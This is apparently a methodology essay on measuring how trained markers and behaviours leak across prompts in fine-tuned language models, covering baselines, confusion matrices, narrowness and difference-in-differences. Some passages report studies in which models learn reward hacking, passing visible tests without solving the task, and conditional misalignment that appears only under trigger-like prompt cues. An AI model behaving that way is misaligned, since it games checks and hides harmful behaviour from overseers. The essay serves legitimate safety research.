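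The rank 4 student seems to have learned nothing about wolves when compared with the untuned model, but training on lists of numbers may lower the rate to about 1% regardless of who wrote them. In that case, the teacher's preference added about eight points. Training a student on numbers from a teacher with no preference would show which reading is right. The team would need to test that control under each system prompt, because the rate also depended on the prompt used at test time.

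#### What a no-marker run should share with a marker run

A no-marker run should match the marker run in everything except the marker: the same examples, number of training steps, adapter settings and, where possible, seeds. If the marker is an ordinary word, only the added copies should be deleted. Recipe A, for example, adds "lantern" at the end of each librarian answer. If an answer already mentioned a lantern because the question was about lighthouses, that mention should stay in both versions. Deleting it would teach the no-marker model to avoid the word and make the baseline too low.

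Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used matched controls of this kind on small Pythia and OLMo models. They had each untuned model write number sequences without any trained preference, then trained control students on those sequences with the same settings as the other students. They report transfer as the rise in the preferred animal's next-token probability over the matched control. Longer training increased transfer in Pythia-160M but also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. The control students deteriorated similarly but did not pick up the preference, which is good evidence that general damage to the model did not cause the transfer.

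In another set-up, the teachers learned from synthetic documents to prefer an animal. The control was a placebo teacher fine-tuned on documents that do not mention animals. An untuned teacher would have been a weaker control because it could not rule out that fine-tuning on synthetic documents could produce the effect regardless of their content.

Matched controls matter most when effects are small. When teacher and student differed in initial weights and in the order of their pretraining data, 19% of Pythia students exceeded every control. The median rise among those students was 0.8 percentage points, which overstates the typical effect because it excludes the other 81%. A drift in style could easily produce a change of that size.

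A no-marker run still can't hold everything else equal, because learning the marker may itself change how the model answers. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, compared an untuned model, a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher, and a student trained on numbers from an animal-loving teacher. With Qwen2.5-7B, about 99% of answers from the first two named a single animal as requested, but only about 50% of answers from the third did. Similarly, if the "lantern" runs write longer answers than the no-marker runs, some of the 5 points may come from the extra text.

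#### Control strings

To check whether a general change in length or style has made "lantern" more common, the team can count a word the model wasn't trained to produce, such as "saddle", in the answers it already has. Suppose "saddle" appears in 1% of the chef answers from the no-marker runs and 3% of those from the "lantern" runs. Something other than training on "saddle" has tripled its rate, and it has probably raised the rate of "lantern" too. If "saddle" stays at 1%, a general change is a less likely explanation for a rise in "lantern".

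The control word should be about as common as the marker but unrelated to it. If the marker is "lantern", "candle" would be a poor choice because training might make it more frequent too, through their shared meaning. A single word's frequency can also change by chance or for reasons specific to that word, so a list of twenty control words, fixed before the team looks at the answers, is much better.

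In a related check, Tang and colleagues varied the prompts instead of the words. They measured the animal token's probability after arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, where an animal would be a very odd continuation. The probability rose much less there than on prompts about preferences. A similar rise would have meant that the training had made the token more likely everywhere.

Some noise will remain in any such comparison, and a placebo test can show how much. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) measured how far word frequencies had risen above their earlier trend, as a sign of chatbot use. Lee then applied the same method to years before ChatGPT, when chatbots could not have been the cause, and still found an excess of 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on how far ahead the trend was projected. Lee counts only an excess above that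 level as a signal. The invented team could similarly compute "leakage" for many untrained words and see how large it gets.

### The swapped-marker design

A team can get its different-marker baseline by training one group of runs on string A and another on string B, then counting both strings in both groups. Each group is the other's baseline. Suppose the invented team trains four more runs on "compass", again with 2,000 answers under the chef prompt.

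| Training | Answers with "lantern" | Answers with "compass" |
|---|---|---|
| Marker "lantern" | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Marker "compass" | 1.5% | 7.0% |
| No marker | 1.0% | 2.0% |

In the top two rows, the diagonal cells (6.0% and 7.0%) show how often each string appeared in the runs that trained it, and the off-diagonal cells (2.5% and 1.5%) are the baselines. "Compass" and "lantern" both exceed their baselines by 4.5 points. "Compass" has the higher diagonal rate, but it's also the more common word.

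The no-marker row is optional in this design, but it provides a baseline for measuring the effect of training on a different marker. Training on "compass" raised "lantern" from 1.0% to 1.5%, so 0.5 of the 5 percentage points of "lantern" leakage may be a side effect of learning any marker, while the other 4.5 are specific to "lantern".

With more than two strings, the table is usually called a *confusion matrix*, and a simple linear model can summarise it:

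$$e_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + \gamma\,\mathbb{1}_{i=j} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is the emission rate of string $j$ in the group trained on string $i$, and $\mu$ is the overall level. The row term $r_i$ accounts for a group producing more of every string, perhaps because its answers are longer. The column term $c_j$ accounts for a string being common in every group. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{i=j}$ is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so $\gamma$ is the increase in emission rate when the group was trained on the string being counted, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. With two strings, $\gamma$ is the diagonal mean minus the off-diagonal mean, here 6.5 − 2.0 = 4.5 points.

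The off-diagonal cells are a fair baseline only if training on one string doesn't change how often the model produces the other. If the strings were "lantern" and "lamp", each group might produce more of both, and $\gamma$ would understate the leakage. The same could happen with two bracketed codes such as [KVX] and [QZJ] if the model learned to write bracketed capitals in general. Comparing the off-diagonal cells with the no-marker row would reveal this effect, which is a good reason to keep that row.

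Cloud and colleagues' original study of subliminal learning included a condition like this, in which students trained on other animals' numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues left it out of their reproduction, noting that the rate was probably near zero for all but one or two animals. Omitting it is an understandable way to save work, but the condition would change the conclusion for those one or two animals.

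#### Confusion matrices for subliminal learning

An experiment on subliminal learning used the full matrix with 410-million-parameter Pythia models. It trained one student on each of three traits: a leaning towards business, politics or entertainment. The training data came from 10,000 questions with two existing answers each. The experimenter steered a teacher towards the trait by altering its internal activity, measured how much this raised the probability of each answer, and then trained the student to prefer the answer whose probability rose more.

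A classifier scored each student's writing for all three traits, and the experimenter subtracted the untrained model's scores. The estimate of $\gamma$ was 0.149 on the classifier's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.061 to 0.238. So each student tended to move towards its own trait more than the general drift would explain. However, there was only one student per trait, and the interval seems to reflect variation between pieces of text, so it is weak evidence about whether new training runs would give the same result.

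A second matrix kept only the entertainment trait and varied the seeds used to build the models. Five teachers and five students gave 25 pairings, with the pairs that shared a seed on the diagonal. The diagonal should have stood out if a shared seed were what mattered, but it didn't clearly do so. Its average advantage peaked at 4,000 training steps and then shrank. Data from one teacher worked better than the rest on all the students. Transfer was mostly limited to two of the five seeds, and an experimenter who tested only those two would have thought it far more dependable than it was.

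### A rare string or an ordinary word

A rare string makes small amounts of leakage much easier to detect. If training raises the emission rate by half a percentage point, the team would expect about 10 answers in 2,000 to contain [KVX], compared with none in the no-marker runs. For "lantern", it would expect about 30, compared with 20 in the no-marker runs, and chance alone could easily produce that gap.

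But the two kinds of marker may not spread in the same way. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted 1,320 short texts, one at a time, into the training of PALM-2, Gemma and Llama models. Each text contained one of twelve ordinary keywords, such as "vermilion" or "ramen". After learning a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model also said that polluted water is sometimes vermilion. The less probable the keyword was in its text before training, the more it spread afterwards. It spread clearly when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little when it was higher.

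Sun and colleagues score spreading as the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before. Dividing by a small number can't be the whole reason unlikely keywords get high scores, because the pattern also holds among the 110 texts that share a keyword, and for those the "before" probabilities on the test prompts are identical. Spreading seems to depend on how unexpected the keyword is at the place where the model learns it.

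By that measure, [KVX] and "lantern" are both very unexpected at the end of a reply about library opening hours, so the result is some reason to expect leakage from either, but not more from one than the other. It also comes from single texts shown a few dozen times, and may not carry over to fine-tuning on many marked answers. The spreading was much weaker when the test prompts had a different theme, such as jobs instead of colours. An ordinary word like "lantern" may therefore leak mainly into answers on related themes, such as camping or ships. [KVX] has no obvious theme, and a model might treat it as formatting that belongs at the end of any answer. For studying how a persona's vocabulary spreads, an ordinary word seems the closer stand-in. For most other purposes, the rare string is the better default because its baseline is so low.

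A marker made of ordinary words must also not share words with the test questions. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, the word list for the terse nurse includes "starter", and the test question is about a dead sourdough starter, so any sensible answer raises the nurse's score, whichever character the model is playing. The researchers therefore based their claims about identity on the anxious novice's list, which shares no words with the question.

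Well-chosen ordinary words can have a low baseline. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, gave Gemma-2-2B-IT eight personas through the prompt, without fine-tuning, and chose marker words from each persona's description before running the experiment. The chef's words include "seasonal" and "simmer", and the engineer's include "scalability" and "latency". The model reviewed three proposals as each persona, using at most 80 tokens per review. Of the 24 reviews, 16 contained at least one of the persona's markers. When Xu removed the persona text, the count fell to 1 of 24.

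The contrast is large, but the 24 baseline results come from only three different answers, each searched for eight lists of words. Xu used greedy decoding, which gives the same answer whenever the prompt is the same, and only three different prompts remain without the persona text. Testing more proposals would make the baseline more reliable. Xu's existing answers could also be used to count one persona's words in another persona's reviews, such as the engineer's words in the chef's reviews, which would show how many of the 16 hits come from the way the model writes any expert review.

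### Differences and ratios

With a marker rate $p$ and a baseline rate $q$, a team can report the difference $p-q$, which estimates how many more answers contain the marker because of the training, or the ratio $p/q$, which is how many times more common the marker has become. For "lantern", the difference is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 6.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for signs of chatbot use in scientific abstracts using both the ratio and the difference between observed and expected word frequencies. They projected the expected 2024 frequencies from the trend in 2021 and 2022. They point out that a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 and a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 are both notable. The first is tenfold but adds only 0.9 percentage points, while the second adds 10 points but has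 a ratio of only 1.2. In their data, "delves" was 28 times as frequent as expected, and the much more common "potential" was 5.2 points above its expected rate.

For leakage, the difference is usually the better figure to report, because a small baseline makes the ratio unstable. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiment on politicians, the Qwen student trained on ordinary numbers named Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for the student whose teacher favoured him. They report a log odds ratio of about 8.6, or an odds ratio in the thousands. If the baseline had been 0.006%, the odds ratio would have been ten times as large, but the difference would still have been about 78 percentage points.

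When the baseline count is zero, the ratio has no value at all. Suppose [KVX] appears in 40 of 2,000 chef answers from marker runs and in none of the 2,000 from no-marker runs. The difference is 2 points, but the ratio would require dividing by zero. (Zero in 2,000 doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, either.)

A common remedy is to add a small number to the counts. The preprint of *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak and colleagues, 2024) computes every frequency as $(a+1)/(b+1)$, where $a$ is the number of abstracts with the word and $b$ is the number of abstracts in that year. With over a million abstracts a year, this makes little difference for most words, but it determines the invented team's ratio. Their counts of 40 and 0 in 2,000 become 41 and 1 in 2,001, a ratio of 41. With 500 answers in each group and the same two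 rates, the counts would be 10 and 0 and the ratio would be 11, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

Another remedy is to set a minimum value for the denominator, so that a nearly absent word can't produce an enormous ratio. This is more stable, but for very rare strings the ratio then depends on the minimum the researcher chose. Ratios work better for words with a baseline well above zero, such as the Korean verb for "suggest", which Lee found in 21.4% of abstracts in 2026 against an expected 5.3%. Readers can calculate both the 16.1-point difference and the fourfold rise from Lee's two rates. They couldn't calculate the difference from a percentage increase alone, such as the 175% rise in "goblin" that OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports without an absolute base rate.

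## Bystander contexts: does the marker appear where it was not trained?

Researchers test bystander contexts, such as the chef prompt in the invented experiment, to see whether the model produces the marker where it was not trained to. These contexts have no standard name. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* uses "other" in one table and "off-prefix" in another (a *prefix* is the fixed text before the user's question), and Nief and colleagues call such a test "mismatched".

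### The grid and narrowness

If the marker rarely appears outside the librarian prompt, the cause could be the training recipe or something about that prompt. To distinguish the two, researchers train a separate model in each context and test every model in every context. The results form a grid with a row for each training context and a column for each evaluation context.

Let $e(s;t)$ be the emission rate under context $s$ of a model trained under context $t$, and let $S_t$ be the set of bystander contexts. *Narrowness* is the rate in the trained context minus the mean rate over the bystanders:

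$$\Delta(t) = e(t;t) - \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{s\in S_t} e(s;t)$$

Narrowness is hard to interpret without the two rates behind it, as five invented models show.

| What the model does | Librarian | Bystander mean | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the marker only as a librarian | 96% | 2% | 94 points |
| Writes it everywhere | 96% | 95% | 1 point |
| Hardly ever writes it | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
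| Writes it in half its librarian answers | 50% | 2% | 48 points |
| Always writes it as a librarian, and often elsewhere | 96% | 48% | 48 points |

A narrowness of 1 point can mean that the marker has spread to every context or that the model never learned it, so a team that reports only narrowness cannot distinguish between these two failures.

The same thing happens in real data. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Qwen3-4B learned *reward hacking*, here meaning writing code to pass the tests it can see without solving the problem. It did so in 69.0% of answers under the training prompt and 69.5% under the other prompts. Narrowness was −0.5 points, so the two rates are needed to see that the behaviour was common everywhere.

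### Goblins under fifteen system prompts

That figure comes from a study of why some trained behaviours stay in their training context and others spread. Of the behaviours it covers, mentioning goblins is the closest to a marker. To produce the training data, Qwen3-4B played a nerdy, playful mentor, with instructions always to include the word, and answered 10,000 requests from a public dataset. The study kept the answers that mentioned a goblin and held out 1,000 requests for testing. It then fine-tuned models on these answers under a different system prompt each time, such as a merchant, a homunculus or a string of random characters.

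They repeated this with reward hacking, short mathematical reasoning, and agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of the four behaviours in each of 15 training contexts, which produced 120 fine-tuned models.

Mentions of goblins spread widely beyond the training context when the training prompt was the generic "You are a helpful assistant." The table gives the rates after that training, with and without a penalty meant to confine the behaviour.

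| Model | Training | Trained context | Bystander mean | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Plain | 56.0% | 39.4% | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | With penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | 60.1% | 50.5% | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% | 57.9 |

The penalty keeps the model's behaviour without an added system prompt close to what it was before fine-tuning:

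$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot\mid s_\emptyset,x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot\mid s_\emptyset,x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $s_\emptyset$ is the default context without an added system prompt, $f_0$ is the original model and $f_\theta$ is the model in training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are and is zero when they agree.

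One of the bystander contexts is the default context, where the penalty acts directly, so it isn't a fair test of whether confinement carries over to new prompts. But it can't explain much of the result, because the goblin average covers 17 contexts. Even a fall from 100% to zero in one of them would lower the average by less than 6 points, and the average for Qwen3-4B fell by about 35 points. The rate in the trained context rose slightly, so the penalty did not increase narrowness by stopping the model from learning.

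Training a model under an unusual system prompt doesn't guarantee that the trained behavior will appear only under that prompt. In a related test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice under the system prompt "The session number is 849172," then asked it general questions unrelated to finance. The model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 57.1% of the time under that prompt and an average of 48.8% of the time under five others.

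#### Distance from the default persona

The researchers attribute this to a default persona, the helpful assistant a model plays when it has no instructions, which they say influences all its other personas. If so, training in a context close to the default would change behaviour everywhere. To measure closeness, they gave the untuned model 10,000 web texts under each system prompt and averaged its internal activity at the last input token. They calculated the distance between two prompts as one minus the cosine of the angle between their averages, then averaged that distance over a band of middle layers.

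Training prompts farther from the default produced narrower behaviour. The mean correlation over the four behaviours was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, with a permutation p-value below 0.0001 for both. In the abstract, the researchers call this a correlation with similarity, which seems to be a slip, since it would reverse the finding. They use distance as a guide to which training prompts will give narrower behaviour than others, not to predict any particular rate.

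A simpler possible explanation is that the marker fails to appear just because the model is in an unfamiliar context. Many of the evaluation prompts are ordinary role descriptions, which may all be fairly close to the default, so a training prompt far from the default would also be far from most of them. The full grid could help separate these explanations. If the distance between the training prompt and each evaluation prompt predicted the rates better than distance from the default did, there would be less reason to attribute the results to the default persona.

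An intervention provides some evidence for the default persona's role. Before the usual training, the researchers taught the model to answer web texts under a playful-mentor prompt as it would with no system prompt. This reduced the distance between the prompt and the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. Narrowness after the usual training fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for wrong agreement and from 18.5 to −0.1 for reward hacking, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins.

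In a control, they aligned two unrelated personas with each other instead, which hardly changed the mentor prompt's distance. Narrowness still fell by 9.1 points for wrong agreement and rose by 7.5 for reward hacking, so changes of that size seem possible without any move towards the default. The 10.6-point fall for goblins is only a little larger, which makes it much weaker evidence than the other two falls.

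#### Matcher, baseline and seeds

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* does not state its rule for matching "goblin". The rule is presumably a search that ignores case, and a different rule could hardly explain a fall from 39.4% to 4.5%. The rule could matter more for the 4.5% itself, because one of the bystander prompts tells the model never to talk about goblins, and an answer that repeated this instruction might count as a mention.

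The researchers also don't report how often the untuned models mention goblins. In a separate experiment with three other training prompts, goblins appeared in 63.8% of answers in the trained context and 0.4% elsewhere, which suggests that the word is rare without training. But a model trained on the same whimsical answers with the goblins removed might mention goblins more often than an untuned model. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the remaining 4.5% and 6.1% is leakage.

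The researchers report no repeated seeds for the supervised fine-tuning, and only three seeds for a separate set of reinforcement-learning experiments. The penalty's effect probably isn't due to a lucky run, because it appears in both models, for both goblins and reward hacking, and again when the researchers mixed in the original model's answers instead of using the penalty. But the difference between 16.6 points of narrowness for Qwen3-4B and 9.6 for Llama-3.1-8B comes from a single run of each model, so it is weak evidence of which model confines behaviour better.

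### Goblins in ChatGPT

The study took its goblins from a real case. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT users a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy". In April 2026, it reported that a reward used to train this personality had favoured answers with creature metaphors. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Relative to its share of responses, Nerdy therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as everything else:

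$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx\frac{26.7}{0.342}\approx 78$$

This compares mentions rather than emission rates, so one response with five goblins counts five times. The two groups of users also chose their own questions, and people who choose a nerdy personality may be more likely to ask about fantasy games. Neither problem seems likely to explain a factor of 78, but a controlled comparison would ask the model the same questions with and without the Nerdy prompt.

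OpenAI also found that as goblin mentions increased under the Nerdy prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it, although only the Nerdy condition received the reward. This is compatible with mentions being heavily concentrated in Nerdy answers. For example, if the rate rises from 0.78% to 7.8% under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% elsewhere, both rates rise tenfold and their ratio stays at 78. Narrowness, the difference between the rates, still grows from 0.77 to 7.7 percentage points, because nearly all of the increase is in Nerdy answers. The proportional rise is more informative than the difference about whether training under one prompt changes behaviour under another.

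OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet the words "goblin" and "gremlin" were more common in its answers than in GPT-5.4's. Ordinary chat may no longer have been a bystander context by then, because a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with these words. OpenAI describes how answers from a rewarded model can enter a later model's training data. A team that reuses model-written answers should search them for the marker before calling any context untrained.

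The overall rate in a product also depends on which contexts people use. Even with no change to the model, retiring Nerdy would cut total goblin mentions by about two thirds if its former users then saw goblins as rarely as everyone else.

### Subtracting the gap that was already there

Narrowness treats the whole gap between the trained and bystander contexts as a result of training. But a librarian may mention lanterns more often than a chef does anyway. *Difference-in-differences* corrects for this by subtracting the same gap in the no-marker runs:

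$$D=(e_{M,T}-e_{M,B})-(e_{N,T}-e_{N,B})$$

$M$ stands for the marker runs, $N$ for the no-marker runs, $T$ for the trained context and $B$ for the bystander context. In the invented "lantern" experiment, the rates are as follows.

| Runs | Librarian | Chef | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker "lantern" | 70% | 6% | 64 points |
| No marker | 4% | 1% | 3 points |

The estimate is (70 − 6) − (4 − 1) = 61 points. Grouping the same four numbers by context gives (70 − 4) − (6 − 1) = 61. Training added 66 points under the librarian prompt and leaked 5 points to the chef prompt. Publishing the 66 and the 5 as well helps because $D$, like narrowness, is near zero if the training worked equally well everywhere or did nothing anywhere.

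The calculation assumes that the gap in the marker runs would also have been 3 points without the marker. If learning the marker made the librarian's answers longer but not the chef's, the librarian would also have mentioned more lanterns because of the extra length, and $D$ would include those mentions.

#### When the test prompt changes the background rate

For a common word, the correction can change the conclusion. Nief and colleagues used a three-by-three grid to test student models that had learned from lists of numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. These are the percentages of answers containing "wolf" with a rank-8 adapter. The narrowness figures are calculated from the other columns.

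| Prompt in fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8 | 12.9 | 18.8 | 5.0 |
| Empty | 1.6 | 19.9 | 18.0 | 10.1 |
| ChatGPT | 0.9 | 13.0 | 97.9 | 91.0 |

The preference is more specific to the empty prompt when measured by narrowness, but more specific to the Qwen prompt when students are compared down each column. Under the Qwen prompt, students trained with another prompt said "wolf" in only 0.9% or 1.6% of answers, and the matching student was more than 19 percentage points higher. Under the empty prompt, the other students said it in about 13% of answers, and the matching student was only 7 points higher.

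The Qwen prompt seems to make "wolf" rare in general, which hides how much training raised its rate under that prompt. The other students can't replace no-marker runs, because they learned from the same kind of teacher.

(These rates may also miss some of the spread. Nief and colleagues note that students with a wolf preference often named the wolverine, which does not contain the string "wolf".)

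An earlier version of the same model can also serve as the baseline. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* reports a two-stage experiment that trained the goblin marker first with no system prompt and then under a system prompt. The final rates were 72.8% in the second training context and 68.0% elsewhere, so narrowness was 4.8 points. But the rates were already 40.2% and 46.4% after the first stage, so the second stage added 32.6 points in its own context and 21.6 elsewhere, a difference of 11.0.

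That is still far below the 63.4 points of narrowness from the same training without a first stage. Earlier training does seem to make later training spread further, but the 4.8 figure includes goblins already present before the second stage.

#### Conditional misalignment in a harmless control

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies models that behave well on standard tests but badly when the prompt contains cues from their training. An experimenter later tried to reproduce this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using difference-in-differences to measure it. The experimenter fine-tuned the model on 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations, intending it as a well-behaved control, but the control became slightly misaligned.

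The cause seems to be a default setting. When a user supplies no system prompt, the model's template inserts one that begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." This sentence was therefore in all 10,000 training examples and in the test that the experimenter had first taken for a neutral baseline.

The main test put 26 questions to the fine-tuned model, 50 times each, with and without the identity sentence. GPT-4o judged the answers.

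| Model | Misaligned, with sentence | Misaligned, without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 4.99% | 2.08% | 2.91 points |
| Untuned | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00 points |

The estimated gap is 2.91 points, and two more training seeds gave 4.16 and 3.68. Almost all of the 2.91 points came from 18 questions the experimenter wrote, mostly requests for practical advice, where the gap averaged 4.19 points. The gap averaged 0.04 points on the eight questions used in earlier studies.

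The identity sentence made the fine-tuned model's answers less coherent, which complicates the estimate. The judge also scored each answer for coherence, and the experimenter dropped the low-scoring ones before calculating the rates. Without the identity sentence, 1,257 of the model's 1,300 answers passed, compared with only 1,084 when it was included. The sentence therefore reduced the share of answers kept by 13 percentage points, which would raise the misalignment rate even if the number of misaligned answers stayed the same.

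Dividing by all 1,300 answers gives 46 misaligned answers with the sentence (3.54%) and 24 without it (1.85%), a gap of 1.69 points. This is smaller than the original gap, but most of the effect remains. Some of the reduction comes from pooling the answers, which alone lowers the gap to 2.33 points, because the original figure gave every question equal weight. The all-answers figure also has a flaw, because it counts every incoherent answer as harmless. A marker study avoids this problem and can keep all the answers, because [KVX] still counts as the marker at the end of an incoherent answer.

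Comparison with the untuned baseline shows that fine-tuning made the model sensitive to the identity sentence, but not that this happened because the sentence was in the training examples. The sentence might have the same effect after any fine-tuning that weakens the model's original tendencies. Training on the same conversations without the sentence would test this.

### A low rate may only mean that the prompt has changed

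Suppose every training example contained exactly the same librarian prompt, and [KVX] now appears in 98% of librarian answers and 2% of chef answers. These rates don't show whether the model has linked the marker to the role of a librarian or only to the wording of that prompt. If it is the wording, any other prompt would give a low rate, even one about libraries.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) makes this objection to a method for keeping unwanted traits out of a model. In the method, which *Inoculation Prompting* describes, researchers train the model with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction for testing. In one example, the training answers are in Spanish and in capitals, and the added instruction is "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without the instruction, the trained model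 writes in capitals but still in English.

The intended explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so the model doesn't learn it as a general habit. Riché and Warncke point out that removing the instruction also creates a mismatch between training and testing, which could suppress any trait the model had learned, including the wanted ones. They use the term *conditionalization* for this effect, in which the model shows a trait much more strongly when the prompt contains a pattern from training.

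They tested this by training with irrelevant prompts, such as a sentence about the rotation of Venus. An irrelevant prompt doesn't give a reason for the unwanted trait, so a lower rate after the prompt is removed suggests that the mismatch caused the drop. They used seven set-ups and repeated two of them with an extra trait, for nine comparisons in total. By their summary, irrelevant prompts suppressed some traits strongly in two comparisons and moderately in five. One was inconclusive, and in the Spanish-and-capitals set-up the irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more.

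#### The rephrasing test

A *rephrasing test* varies the training prompt instead. Researchers replace one fixed instruction with many paraphrases, often thousands, so that the model can no longer rely on one exact wording. If the trait then becomes more common in other contexts, the fixed wording had probably helped confine it.

In one set-up, Riché and Warncke trained a model on playful answers in French, wanting it to learn only the French. Training with a fixed instruction to be playful suppressed both traits at test time, when the instruction was absent. When they trained with thousands of rephrasings of the instruction instead, most of the French came back and playfulness rose only slightly. This suggests that the model had produced less French simply because the fixed instruction was missing from the test prompts.

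The unwanted trait usually returned as well. In three set-ups, the researchers trained models on bad medical advice, insecure code or reward hacking, then tested them for harmful behaviour on unrelated questions. Fixed instructions had reduced this behaviour in all three, though one of the two instructions tried with insecure code did not work. Rephrasing the instructions removed most or all of the reduction.

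The mismatch may not have caused the whole reduction, because varied wording may also make it harder for the model to learn that the instruction explains the trait. Riché and Warncke say they can't separate the two effects. They also used one training seed for each point, so the pattern over several set-ups is better evidence than any one result. They think inoculation does work in some cases, and that the mismatch inflates its measured effect.

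*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* provides evidence that a mismatch between training and test prompts doesn't explain all of inoculation's protection. In three models with 6.9 billion parameters, a strong training instruction cut misalignment from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and instructions that asked for the trait reduced it more than placebo prompts did. Part of the protection remained even when the instruction was also present at test time, which removed the mismatch.

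The invented team could run the same test by training recipe A with several hundred versions of the librarian prompt. If the chef rate rose from 2% to 15%, the fixed wording would explain much of why the marker had stayed confined to the librarian prompt. If the rate stayed at 2%, the role itself would be a more plausible cause. As a second check, the team could train [KVX] under the sentence about Venus. If the chef rate were 2% there too, the librarian role would confine the marker no better than that sentence does.

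The original 2% is still the correct rate at which the chef prompt produces [KVX] after this training. The objection applies to explanations of that rate, and to comparisons between recipes that change the prompts. If recipe A used one librarian prompt and recipe B used many, a higher chef rate for B might come only from the varied wording. Riché and Warncke suggest using separate system prompts for the baseline, the intervention and the test, so that the test prompt is new to both groups of models.

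### Choosing the bystander contexts

Bystander contexts should include some close to the trained context and some far from it. If the trained context is a librarian, an archivist or a bookseller would be close and a pilot would be far. A team that tests only far contexts can miss nearly all the leakage. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. With no system prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of general questions. The rate was 25.0% when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data.

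Similar wording can matter even when the meaning is opposite. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give answers that fit Hitler's biography, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked each model its name 1,000 times and counted the answers containing "Hitler", a measure very like an emission rate.

The marker rate was close to 100% under the training prompt and nearly zero with no system prompt, but it was substantial under "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate was 0% in some runs and reached 90% in others. With a different training prompt, the marker appeared only under prompts very close to that one, so how much the marker spreads to other prompts depends on the training prompt as well as the training recipe.

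Dubiński and colleagues also excluded one of the ten runs from the near-zero figure because its model still gave the name without a system prompt. This is reasonable for studying what happens after suppression succeeds, but it would make an estimate of how often a recipe leaks too low, because it removes the run that leaked most.

Choosing near contexts by eye is unreliable. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that similarity of wording only partly predicts which prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour. Prompts were more likely to bring it back when they put the model into an internal state like the one produced by the training prompt. A team with access to the model's internal activity could therefore use the untuned model to rank candidate prompts by this internal similarity and choose some from each end of the list.

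Nearly every set of bystander contexts should include "no system prompt", since many people use models that way. The team should print the complete text that the model receives, to check that the template hasn't inserted the trained context. Even a prompt with an empty system prompt shares formatting tokens with the training data, because the template adds them to every conversation. Nief and colleagues found that a preference learned with an empty system prompt disappeared when they switched the adapter off at those tokens.

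Prompts that ask for the marker don't belong in the average. "End every reply with a tag in square brackets" might produce [KVX] because the model follows instructions, and a model playing a lamp seller would mention lanterns without any training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* leaves out prompts that explicitly request the behaviour. It does include the one that forbids goblins, which instead tests whether an instruction can override the training. That rate is worth measuring, but averaging it with the others could make the marker look more confined to its trained context than it is.

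The average also depends on how many near and far contexts the team chooses. Suppose [KVX] appears in 30% of answers under an archivist prompt and 2% under each of the chef prompt, the pilot prompt and no system prompt. The average across these bystander contexts is 9%. Removing the archivist lowers it to 2%, and adding ten more personas at 2% to the original four lowers it to 4%, though the model is the same. The team should choose the contexts before testing and publish the rate for each one.

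## Near-miss triggers: what exactly sets the marker off?

A team can vary the trigger as well as the persona around it. Suppose a model writes its marker in nearly every answer when a code word ends the question, and almost never when the question stands alone. The model may have learned the code word, or it may be responding to any unusual string, to the code word's first few letters, or to any extra text after the question. Each explanation would produce the same two rates.

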